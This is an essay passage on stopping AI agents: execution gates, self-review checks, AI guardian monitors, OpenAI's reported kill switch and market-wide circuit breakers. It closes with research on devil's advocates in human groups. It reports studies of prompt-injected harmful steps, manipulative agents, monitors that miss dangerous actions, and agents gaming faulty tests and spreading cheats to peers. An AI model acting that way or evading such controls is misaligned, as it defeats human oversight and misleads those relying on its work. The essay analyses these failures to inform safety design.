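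The gate also has to detect when an action is repeated. A label such as "refund for order 1234" works because it stays the same when a step repeats. If the software creates a new label for each attempt, the gate releases the refund twice. If two different refunds share a label, the gate refuses the second, but someone can see the refusal.

A gate can have faults. Randomized tests of an early version showed that it could release the same held action twice, and a more exhaustive search then showed that it could record an action as both released and rejected. Khan corrected both errors. Even a correct gate can't reverse a payment it has released or stop a person from approving the wrong request.

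Switching frameworks may fix only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system designed to resume interrupted programs reliably. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but parallel branches still acted during a pause.

In Yue's case, a gate would have held the first deletion even though the model no longer had her instruction. It would also have let her cancel the run before anything was deleted, whereas a stop message in a chat only gives the model more text to consider.

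### Safety checks that only advise

Some agents review their own plans for danger before carrying them out, but this review has the same weakness as Yue's messages if the software doesn't have to act on it. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, inserted a harmful step into agents' plans and had the model that made each plan check it. The same check was used under two conditions. In one, the software recorded any warning and continued, while in the other, a warning ended the run. The table shows how often the harmful step succeeded.

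| Set of tasks | Warnings recorded only | Warnings end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, including open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, an independent benchmark | 56.2% | 15.4% |

The protection a check provides is roughly the chance that it notices the danger multiplied by the chance that the software then stops. If the second chance is zero, raising the first from 70% to 95% adds no protection. Wang found that the chance of stopping was close to zero by default in all five agent designs tested, including LangChain and AutoGen, because their designers had added self-review to improve answers, not to block attacks.

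Wang's formula slightly exaggerates the problem because it implies that every attack succeeds when warnings have no effect, yet about half failed anyway. But the comparison doesn't depend on the formula, and a fall from 48.3% to 10.8% with the same check is large.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded did so because the software could not interpret the check's warnings. On the 200 tasks, Grok-4.3's check often gave verdicts in a form the program did not recognize, and 31.7% of attacks on it succeeded. Halting on every unreadable verdict would stop the attacks that get through this way, but it would also halt more harmless runs.

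False trips were rare in these tests. Making the warnings trigger a halt stopped 1.6% of harmless tasks on average. That average comes from only four halts, one in 50 tasks for each of four models and none for the fifth. Even at that rate, most halts would be false trips if attacks were rare enough.

### Triggers that use judgment

A count of steps or deletions doesn't show whether the agent has a good reason for them. An AI monitor can consider the reason, though it can also misjudge it. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested such a monitor on groups of agents that planned trips, wrote software or did similar work in a simulation. One agent in each group secretly tried to get the others to do something harmful. A "guardian agent" read the messages between them and ended the run as soon as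 it judged any agent hostile.

The guardian reduced the success rate of these attacks by a relative 27% for GPT-4.1, from about 76% to about 55%, and by a relative 63% for Mistral's model. The reductions for two other models fell in between. These models are now old, and a newer one might well make a better guardian. It might also face a more persuasive attacker, since the more capable models in the same tests were often easier to mislead.

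The guardian seemed to do no harm when every agent was honest. Over 500 runs in each setting, an AI judge gave the results an average of 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, a difference that was not significant. However, an average score can hide occasional false trips. If a run that the guardian wrongly ended scored 1 instead of 3.6, false trips in 2% of runs would lower the average by only 0.05.

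False trips are easier to see where doing nothing is dangerous. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated emergency service, with tools to dispatch responders, send public alerts and look up citizens' records. Some messages described real emergencies, and others contained attempts to manipulate the agent. It compared agents without a safeguard, agents told "when in doubt, do not act; escalate", and agents behind a gate that sent a consequential tool call to a person only if the incoming text showed signs of manipulation. The table shows the share of genuine emergencies that each group missed.

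| Model | No safeguard | Told not to act when in doubt | Gate for suspicious calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% |

The cautious instruction had almost no benefit, because attacks succeeded at most 3.7% of the time even without a safeguard. Yusuf and colleagues combined both kinds of error into one harm score, weighting each by how much harm it would do. The cautious agents scored worst on all three models, and the gated agents scored best or tied for best.

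The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the figures for Sonnet and GPT-5 appear to rest on only eight or nine emergencies each. The scoring also required the agent to act on an urgent call, so an agent may have received no credit for passing the call to a person. GPT-5 missed fewer emergencies with the gate in place, and Yusuf and colleagues credit this to another part of the safeguard, an added instruction that marked which text came from outside. The gate can't explain the improvement because it can only hold actions back.

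Still, the comparison shows the danger of a broad trigger. "When in doubt" applied to most emergencies because callers are often unclear, while signs of manipulation appeared mainly in the attacks. The narrow trigger missed the one attack that succeeded behind the gate, whose wording matched none of its patterns.

### How long a stop takes

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a kill switch for its research experiments, after agents it was testing had attacked outside systems earlier in the year. Every request an experiment sends to a model includes the experiment's identification number. The servers that run the models check this number with Control Room before responding, and reject the request if someone has stopped the experiment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reported that, according to OpenAI, an experiment can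 continue for at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction. The delay occurs because the servers can reuse a recent permission stored in a cache instead of checking with Control Room every time.

Like Khan's gate, Control Room works outside the program it has to stop, so a bug in an experiment's code can't disable it. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that the servers refuse all research requests if Control Room itself breaks down. A breakdown therefore causes a false trip for every experiment at once, which OpenAI can accept in research because it mostly wastes time. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that other companies use. OpenAI has separate ways to shut those off.

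The 35 seconds cover only the halt itself. Before that, detecting the problem and deciding what to do can each take far longer. In an incident in September, before Control Room, an alert reached OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, but they needed two and a half hours to shut the experiment down, according to Clubic. Under rules OpenAI described in August, teams that receive a warning have 30 minutes to establish that it is false before the company expects them to pause the activity.

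If the alert again takes 15 minutes, the team uses its full 30, and Control Room then takes 35 seconds, the agent runs for almost 46 minutes. Control Room accounts for little more than 1% of that time, so making it instantaneous, as OpenAI hopes to do, would save only 35 seconds. Not waiting for the team would save 30 minutes, and in serious cases OpenAI does let its monitoring software order the stop itself. Nobody can then catch the software's mistakes before the agent is stopped. Monitoring also uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

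Even 35 seconds can be a long time for a process that acts several times a second. Since Control Room cuts off only the model's answers, a program that the agent started earlier might keep running unless something else stops it, as the cancelled tools did in Khan's tests.

### Halting or steering

Software can steer an agent to a safe alternative instead of stopping it. It can refuse one action and explain why, so that the agent looks for another way, or it can replace the action with a milder one. For example, when an e-mail agent tries to delete a message, the software could move it to an archive folder, and when the agent tries to send one, the software could save it as a draft.

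False trips do less harm when the agent is steered instead of stopped, which is partly why Anthropic could accept many wrong refusals in Claude Code. Khan's gate has a similar advantage because it holds one e-mail while the same agent keeps reading a database. A full halt can also cause damage if it leaves work half finished, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other.

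The main argument against steering is that it leaves the cause in place. In Wang's tests, agents that were warned and made a new plan never returned to a clean plan in 217 attempts. The test was harsh because it put the harmful step back into each new plan, but an attacker with lasting access could do the same. Yue's agent had lost the instruction to wait, and refusing one deletion would not have restored that instruction. Archiving her e-mails would have saved them, though she would still have had to restore more than 200 of them.

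Each further attempt also gives the check another chance to miss. Anthropic's check missed 17% of dangerous actions in its published tests. If an agent makes five dangerous attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%. Halting at the third refusal in a row lowers this to 43%, and halting at the first lowers it to 17%. Real attempts by one agent resemble each other, so halting early probably reduces the risk by less than this calculation implies, but it still reduces it.

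It therefore seems sensible to steer an agent when a single action would cause the harm and a reversible substitute exists, and to halt it when refusals accumulate or the next mistake could be permanent. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row already combines steering and halting.

Pausing an agent is a compromise between stopping it and letting it continue. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions, which it described in July, reviews the whole course of an agent's work and can pause the agent and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user lets the agent continue and has lost only some time, provided the software resumes properly. If the framework repeats earlier steps when it resumes, an agent that had just paid an invoice could pay it again each time the user dismissed a false alarm.

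## Proposed halts for markets and populations of AI agents

A group of agents can do serious damage even when every agent stays within its limits. Suppose 10,000 households each have an agent that may change their electricity supplier once a day. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it within minutes. The supplier can't buy that much power cheaply, so it raises its price, and the next day all the agents leave for the new cheapest supplier. A gate that checked each agent's requests separately would approve every one. Reid and colleagues describe cycles like this and warn that the feedback can amplify a small disturbance into a crash.

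The agents in this example move together because they react to the same price. Agents can also move together by copying one another, for instance when one leaves a shortcut in a shared file. In both cases, a breaker has to measure the whole group's behavior.

### A tiered breaker

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a circuit breaker for populations of AI agents. The agents would interact in a controlled market separated from the open internet, and the market's operator would monitor the whole population. Signals that could trigger a halt include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools.

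The market first raises transaction costs or limits the rate of requests for unusually active agents or parts of the market. If that isn't enough, it can go as far as pausing all non-essential activity everywhere.

A fee deters only the switches that save less than the fee, while a rate limit delays switches regardless of how much they save. If the market charges 60 cents per switch, an agent has no reason to change a household's supplier to save 50 cents, but it would still do so to save $20. The fee would do little to deter an agent that expects to lose thousands of dollars unless it sells at once, so stopping a panic probably requires a rate limit or a pause.

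After a halt, full operation resumes only once someone has diagnosed the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Stock exchanges instead restart after a fixed time, whether or not anyone understands the fall. Waiting for a diagnosis avoids restarting a faulty process, but a halt triggered by a false alarm then lasts as long as the investigation. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds or time limits, and they acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

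They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the triggers hidden. Hiding them might also weaken the magnet effect, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the operator had applied the rule fairly. That matters because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, powerful people or the agents themselves might capture the central controls.

### Who could operate it

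The answer depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Who could halt the whole group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One organization runs every agent | That organization | Testing agents singly misses failures of the group |
| Several organizations share a set of rules | The platform or marketplace they share | It needs data from every participant |
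| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody alone | No operator controls all the platforms involved |

In a shared marketplace, each company can monitor its own agents but not the pattern they form with other companies' agents. The platform can monitor that pattern if its rules require members to share data. Reid and colleagues also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would slow a feedback loop before any circuit breaker trips.

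If one marketplace on the open internet paused, the same agents would remain active elsewhere, much as stocks kept trading when the futures paused in May 2010. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business, and a halt triggered by mistake could be expensive.

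### Halts in a simulated market

Nobody appears to have published a test of a population-wide breaker on live language-model agents. The closest is a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), based on decisions recorded from three models. Each model made 324 decisions about a holding of 300 shares. When the information included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, the DeepSeek and Gemini models always sold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

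Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a $100 stock. Hundreds of agents followed the recorded patterns, each deciding once every four minutes. The table shows the average maximum price fall with 400 DeepSeek-like agents, after a false headline and during a crash that other traders had started.

| Safeguard | False headline | Crash started by others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
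| Pause modeled on the US single-stock rule | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange-style pause never triggered in 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the rule's moving price band to follow the price down. The freeze worked better because it compared the price with its level a minute earlier. If the price had fallen by more than three standard deviations of normal one-minute movements, the freeze held new orders for ten minutes, without waiting for a model to respond.

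This sensitivity also caused false trips. In an hour without any shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek-like agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini-like agents 2.4 times, because their ordinary trading moved the price. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

A safeguard's action after it trips matters as much as its threshold. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% loss limit with one that sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

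The simulation probably overstates how well the freeze works. Its other traders always bought when the price fell below the true value, whereas in May 2010 many firms' own breakers stopped them from trading. Freezing the agents helped because they were mostly sellers in a crash, but freezing agents that supplied most of the bids could make a crash worse. The shared four-minute cycle also made the headline more likely to cause a crash. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%.

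Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and related risks from AI trading agents. As Wang and Saxena describe them, neither the warning nor the questions included a proposal for a halt designed for such agents. The existing American and European rules apply to each firm separately, so they wouldn't necessarily catch thousands of small accounts at different brokers selling together.

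### How cheating spreads

Agents that copy one another pose a different problem, because a fault can keep spreading after the original signal has gone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, writing down the design and predictions of each beforehand. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

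Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

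Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat provides both permission and a working method, and that rejection removes only the permission. Deleting the rejected code might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

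Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat labeled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks, each with 256 agents, one of them a planted cheater. Every agent could read the code of six neighbors. In networks where nobody posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

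The planted cheater's six neighbors were only 3% of the 191 agents Vaid measured, so most of the initial 11% must have cheated for another reason. Watching honest code fail may have discouraged them, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating seems to spread between agents, but how far depends heavily on the task.

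Something similar happened in a group of 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a library the others used, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The group cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, the technology site tbreak reports. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no tools to stop the spread. Tomašev and colleagues list a sudden jump in success rates as a possible trigger for restricting agents, and that trigger might have caught this case.

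Evidence from incidents is weaker than evidence from experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behavior seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced one another.

### How many agents a breaker must isolate

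Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a model from the study of epidemics. The key quantity is the average number of agents to which one faulty agent passes its fault:

R = agents reached while faulty × chance that each adopts the fault

If a faulty agent reaches five others and each has a 30% chance of adopting the fault, it passes the fault to 1.5 agents on average (R = 1.5). Starting from one faulty agent, the second round adds an average of 2.25 and the tenth adds about 58. A breaker that isolates a share *f* of faulty agents before they pass on the fault reduces R to 1.5 × (1 − *f*), which is below 1 only if *f* is more than a third.

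Isolating just over a third eventually ends the outbreak, but the outbreak can still become large. When R is below 1, the average number of agents infected, including the first, is 1 / (1 − R).

| Share isolated in time | R | Average number of faulty agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Can keep growing until few unaffected agents remain |
| 35% | 0.975 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

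The same condition sets a time limit. If a faulty agent would pass on its fault at a steady rate for an hour, the breaker must isolate every such agent within 40 minutes. If the breaker misses one in five, it must isolate the rest within 35 minutes.

These figures assume that all agents are alike and that there are always new ones to affect. Real values of R are unknown. Wu and colleagues planted unfinished harmful work as if another agent had begun it, then measured whether an agent would continue it, but not whether it spread further. Across 20 scenarios and four model setups, agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases where they inherited the unfinished work.

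Isolation must also cover what the faulty agent has written, because other agents can still copy its code from the record after it is removed. If six agents read each rejected cheat and 34% of them copy it, as in Vaid's reviewer experiment, each cheat leads to about two more, even though the reviewer catches nearly every cheat.

A breaker can limit which agents it blocks by following the connections between them. In a calculation for 17 agents, *Recursive Governance* (2026) found that when one agent failed, the six that depended on it directly or indirectly had to be blocked, while the other ten kept running. This relies on an accurate map of the connections. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a default network, which a map of the intended connections would omit.

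### Why the fault can survive a reset

Removing the agents that started a problem may not end it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups, usually of 50 agents, choosing between two opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others' opinions and stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

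One formula described almost all the results. The chance that an agent chooses opinion A is

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts with that majority will tend to stay with B, even though its members lean towards A.

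De Marzo and colleagues found that a group could become stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. They then added agents with fixed opinions and later removed them. On one contested social question, 35 such agents permanently changed the view of a group of 50, but on renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some other cases, a number equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to cause a lasting change.

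The agents saw no arguments or evidence, and many of the questions, such as choosing between cats and dogs, had no right answer. Agents that can check facts may be harder to sway. Even so, the result suggests that a breaker could remove every agent that caused a false consensus, and the remaining agents could still hold it when the group restarts.

Restarting the remaining agents may not help either. In Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent that received only its predecessor's notes was much less likely to repeat a cheat on a new problem than an agent continuing the same conversation (39% versus 70%). But De Marzo and colleagues' agents already started afresh at every step, and the list of other agents' opinions was enough to keep the group's opinion from changing. An operator resetting such a group would therefore also need to clear that list and restart with a blind vote.

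## Devil's advocates in human groups

A blind vote can break a false consensus, but a much older method is to appoint someone to argue against it. In 1587 the Catholic Church created an office to contest proposals to declare someone a saint. Its holder was formally called the Promoter of the Faith but became better known as the devil's advocate. The job was to document every possible argument against the candidate, according to Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. The advocate might argue, for example, that all the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

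The Church abolished the traditional office in 1983, when it streamlined the procedure. It is hard to judge how well the office worked, because the advocate was only one of several checks in a process that could take decades or centuries, and no one can independently establish who deserved to be a saint.

The psychologist Irving Janis recommended that governments use devil's advocates in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He used "groupthink" to describe how members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. Janis advised leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at first, bring in outside experts, and assign at least one member to play devil's advocate at each meeting. He wanted advocates to argue as well as a good lawyer would, because a token objector might only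 reassure the group that it had considered the other side.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, says in Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. Conformity probably explains part of this, but most jurors have heard the same evidence and may simply be right.

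### Assigned critics compared with consensus

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for small groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company. In the devil's-advocacy groups, half the members wrote down a plan and the assumptions behind it. The other half criticized the plan, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics produced a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the two sides then debated which assumptions to keep. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

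Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better assumptions and recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again, which matters if the same people have to carry out the plan.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to look for the reason. Groups that used either kind of conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their members averaged when working alone. Consensus groups did not, so discussion without an opponent seems to have failed to use some of what the members knew.

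It is less clear which kind of conflict works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports that among 25 groups given a complex planning task, devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The finding on assumptions is the reverse of the 1986 result.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on both techniques. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Much of this research compared devil's advocacy with uncontested expert advice, which is easier to beat than a good discussion.

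The improvement may also have little to do with dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques also impose a structure on the discussion. A group that has to write down its assumptions and go through them one at a time might find its mistakes without a critic. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give consensus groups the same structure but no critic.

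### Assigned compared with authentic dissent

Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an excerpt from her book.

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favored less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted the messages each participant saw, and in the script two of the others agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed as well. In others the third argued for a much higher award, supposedly either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical whichever reason was given.

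Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial view.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate sincerely holds the assigned view. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member worked for the experimenters and typed the same objections in every group. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

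| Had the experimenter asked for a devil's advocate? | What the group knew about the dissenter's own view | Did participants find more solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| No | She disagreed with the majority | Yes |
| Yes | Nothing | No |
| Yes | She agreed with the majority | No |
| Yes | She disagreed with the majority | No |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, the group read the same words from someone it knew believed them. The only difference was the experimenter's request, which was enough to remove the benefit. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly, though this doesn't prove they were equally ineffective.

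Using one script isolates the effect of the role, but it also prevented both kinds of dissenter from answering replies, dropping weak points or pressing strong ones, which is much of what makes an argument effective. The experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues observe that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading a dissenting message may affect people differently from arguing with a colleague.

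An experiment with live discussion supported a similar conclusion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how strongly each group favored information that supported its preferred option.

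Real disagreement reduced this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because a group that is sure of its answer has little reason to look for evidence against it. The study had only 67 groups across the four combinations, or about 17 in each if divided evenly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Dissenters who are wrong

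An authentic dissenter may help only because they know the right answer. To rule this out, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used a problem called a hidden profile, in which no member can find the best option alone. Suppose three managers are choosing between two candidates. Anna has six strengths, but each manager knows about a different two of them. Ben has four strengths, all known to all three managers. Each manager sees four strengths in Ben and two in Anna, and so prefers Ben, although together they know enough to see that Anna is better.

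Groups are bad at hidden-profile problems. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's original 1985 study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the same facts were split among members. Members tend to negotiate between the preferences they arrived with, and when they discuss facts, they mostly repeat the ones everyone already knows.

In the 2006 experiment, 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even if all their initial preferences were wrong, and better still if one member had favored the right candidate from the start. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another. Disagreement helped mainly by making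 discussion more intensive and partly by making it less biased.

The 2006 experiment is probably the best evidence that dissent itself improves decisions, because it measured whether groups got the answer right. Earlier results were mixed. In the 1985 study, groups with two opposing factions solved the problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed, but the attempt to create the factions had not worked well. The 2006 experiment had no assigned devil's advocate, so it can't show how much of the benefit a role-player could provide.

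Disagreement can also do harm outside the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of work teams and found that teams with more disagreement over their tasks tended to perform worse. The studies are weaker evidence about cause than the experiments, because they were mostly correlational and a failing team has more to argue about.

### Why a role may persuade less

One explanation is that an assigned objection carries no information about whether the group is wrong. Suppose a committee makes the wrong decision one time in ten. A devil's advocate objects every time, so the objection leaves the chance of an error at 10%. Now suppose a colleague objects to 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. In 100 decisions, she would object to 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones, so when she objects, the chance of an error is 6 in 15, or 40%.

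A sensible listener should take a sincere dissenter's objection more seriously than a devil's advocate's, even before hearing the reasons for it. The devil's advocate has to rely on the arguments alone, and people who have already made up their minds may not examine those closely.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. In the 2001 experiment, participants knew that one devil's advocate held the view she was arguing, so her opinion should have been as informative as the authentic dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people deal differently with someone who is playing a part. Listeners know the objection will end with the exercise, so they see no point in trying to change a role-player's mind and no need to work out why that person disagrees.

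A devil's advocate may also give the group practice in defending its position. After answering several objections, members may feel that they have tested their view when they have only rehearsed it. That would explain why participants in Nemeth's first experiment generated more support for their original position. If so, a weak devil's advocate could be worse than none, because the group would become more confident without learning anything new.

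### Finding dissent on demand

A group can't order authentic dissent. If everyone agrees, nobody can disagree sincerely, and that is when a false consensus is most dangerous. Even members with doubts may keep quiet, because dissenters are often unpopular. A manager can, however, appoint a devil's advocate at short notice, and the studies of strategic planning suggest that doing so is better than letting the group reach agreement unchallenged.

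One way to make authentic dissent more likely is to look for a critic outside the group, as the Church did after abolishing the office of devil's advocate. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her when it was considering her for sainthood. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny, but there is no way to check.

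A leader can also choose members who already disagree, as the German experimenters did, or collect everyone's opinion before the discussion starts. This works only if somebody suitable holds another view. Nemeth warns that choosing people of different sex or ethnicity doesn't guarantee different views, since presidents often appoint demographically mixed cabinets of people who think alike.

At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. It may avoid rehearsed defenses, because the people who made the decision have to build the opposing case themselves. But the evidence from Finchwood is anecdotal, and the firm's staff may share the same blind spots. An AI devil's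 advocate would be easier to arrange than any of these critics, but people would still know that it had been assigned the role.

### Israel's devil's advocate office

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had not expected a war. In *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, Kaplan (2017) blames a fixed belief about Arab intentions, known as "the Concept", that had taken hold in the military establishment. After the war, military intelligence set up an office to challenge its own assessments. Hebrew-speaking colleagues call the office *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

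According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the office regularly criticized the analysts' assessments, wrote papers arguing against them, and examined sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defense establishment thought unlikely. Its staff were experienced officers known for original thinking, and the analysts respected them. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision makers, so the analysts they criticized couldn't block the memos.

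Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing his or her own department's conclusions, but analysts seldom did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments may already have included their views, and adds that senior officers did not criticize those who wrote memos. Analysts who had failed to persuade their department may also have seen little point in trying again on paper. Kuperwasser headed the research division until 2006, so he knew the system well but was also describing criticism of his own work.

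In 2023, the prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the head of the office challenged this view four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. He sent notes to military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September, and made his case at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

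The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. This account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, when he had an obvious reason to emphasize his foresight. But he described notes that many people had received, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

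The warning was a good challenge to the prevailing assessment because it identified the mistaken assumption and gave reasons to doubt it. It was less useful as a guide to action because the reported argument did not include a date, a place or a method. A "confrontation" with Hamas might have meant rocket fire, so a commander who believed the warning could still have been unprepared for a mass raid across the border.

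The office had excellent access but apparently little power. Kuperwasser mentions no authority to change the official assessment, order further intelligence collection or raise the level of alert. Decision makers could read its notes and do nothing, without having to explain why.

The officer's role as a professional objector may not be why they discounted his warning, because a sergeant whom nobody had assigned to object fared no better. At about the same time, the sergeant, known as "V" and serving in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior intelligence officers by e-mail that a Hamas plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Still, readers may have found it hard to tell whether the officer meant what he wrote. He seems to have believed it,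 but his office also routinely wrote about unlikely disasters.

### When nobody adds up the warnings

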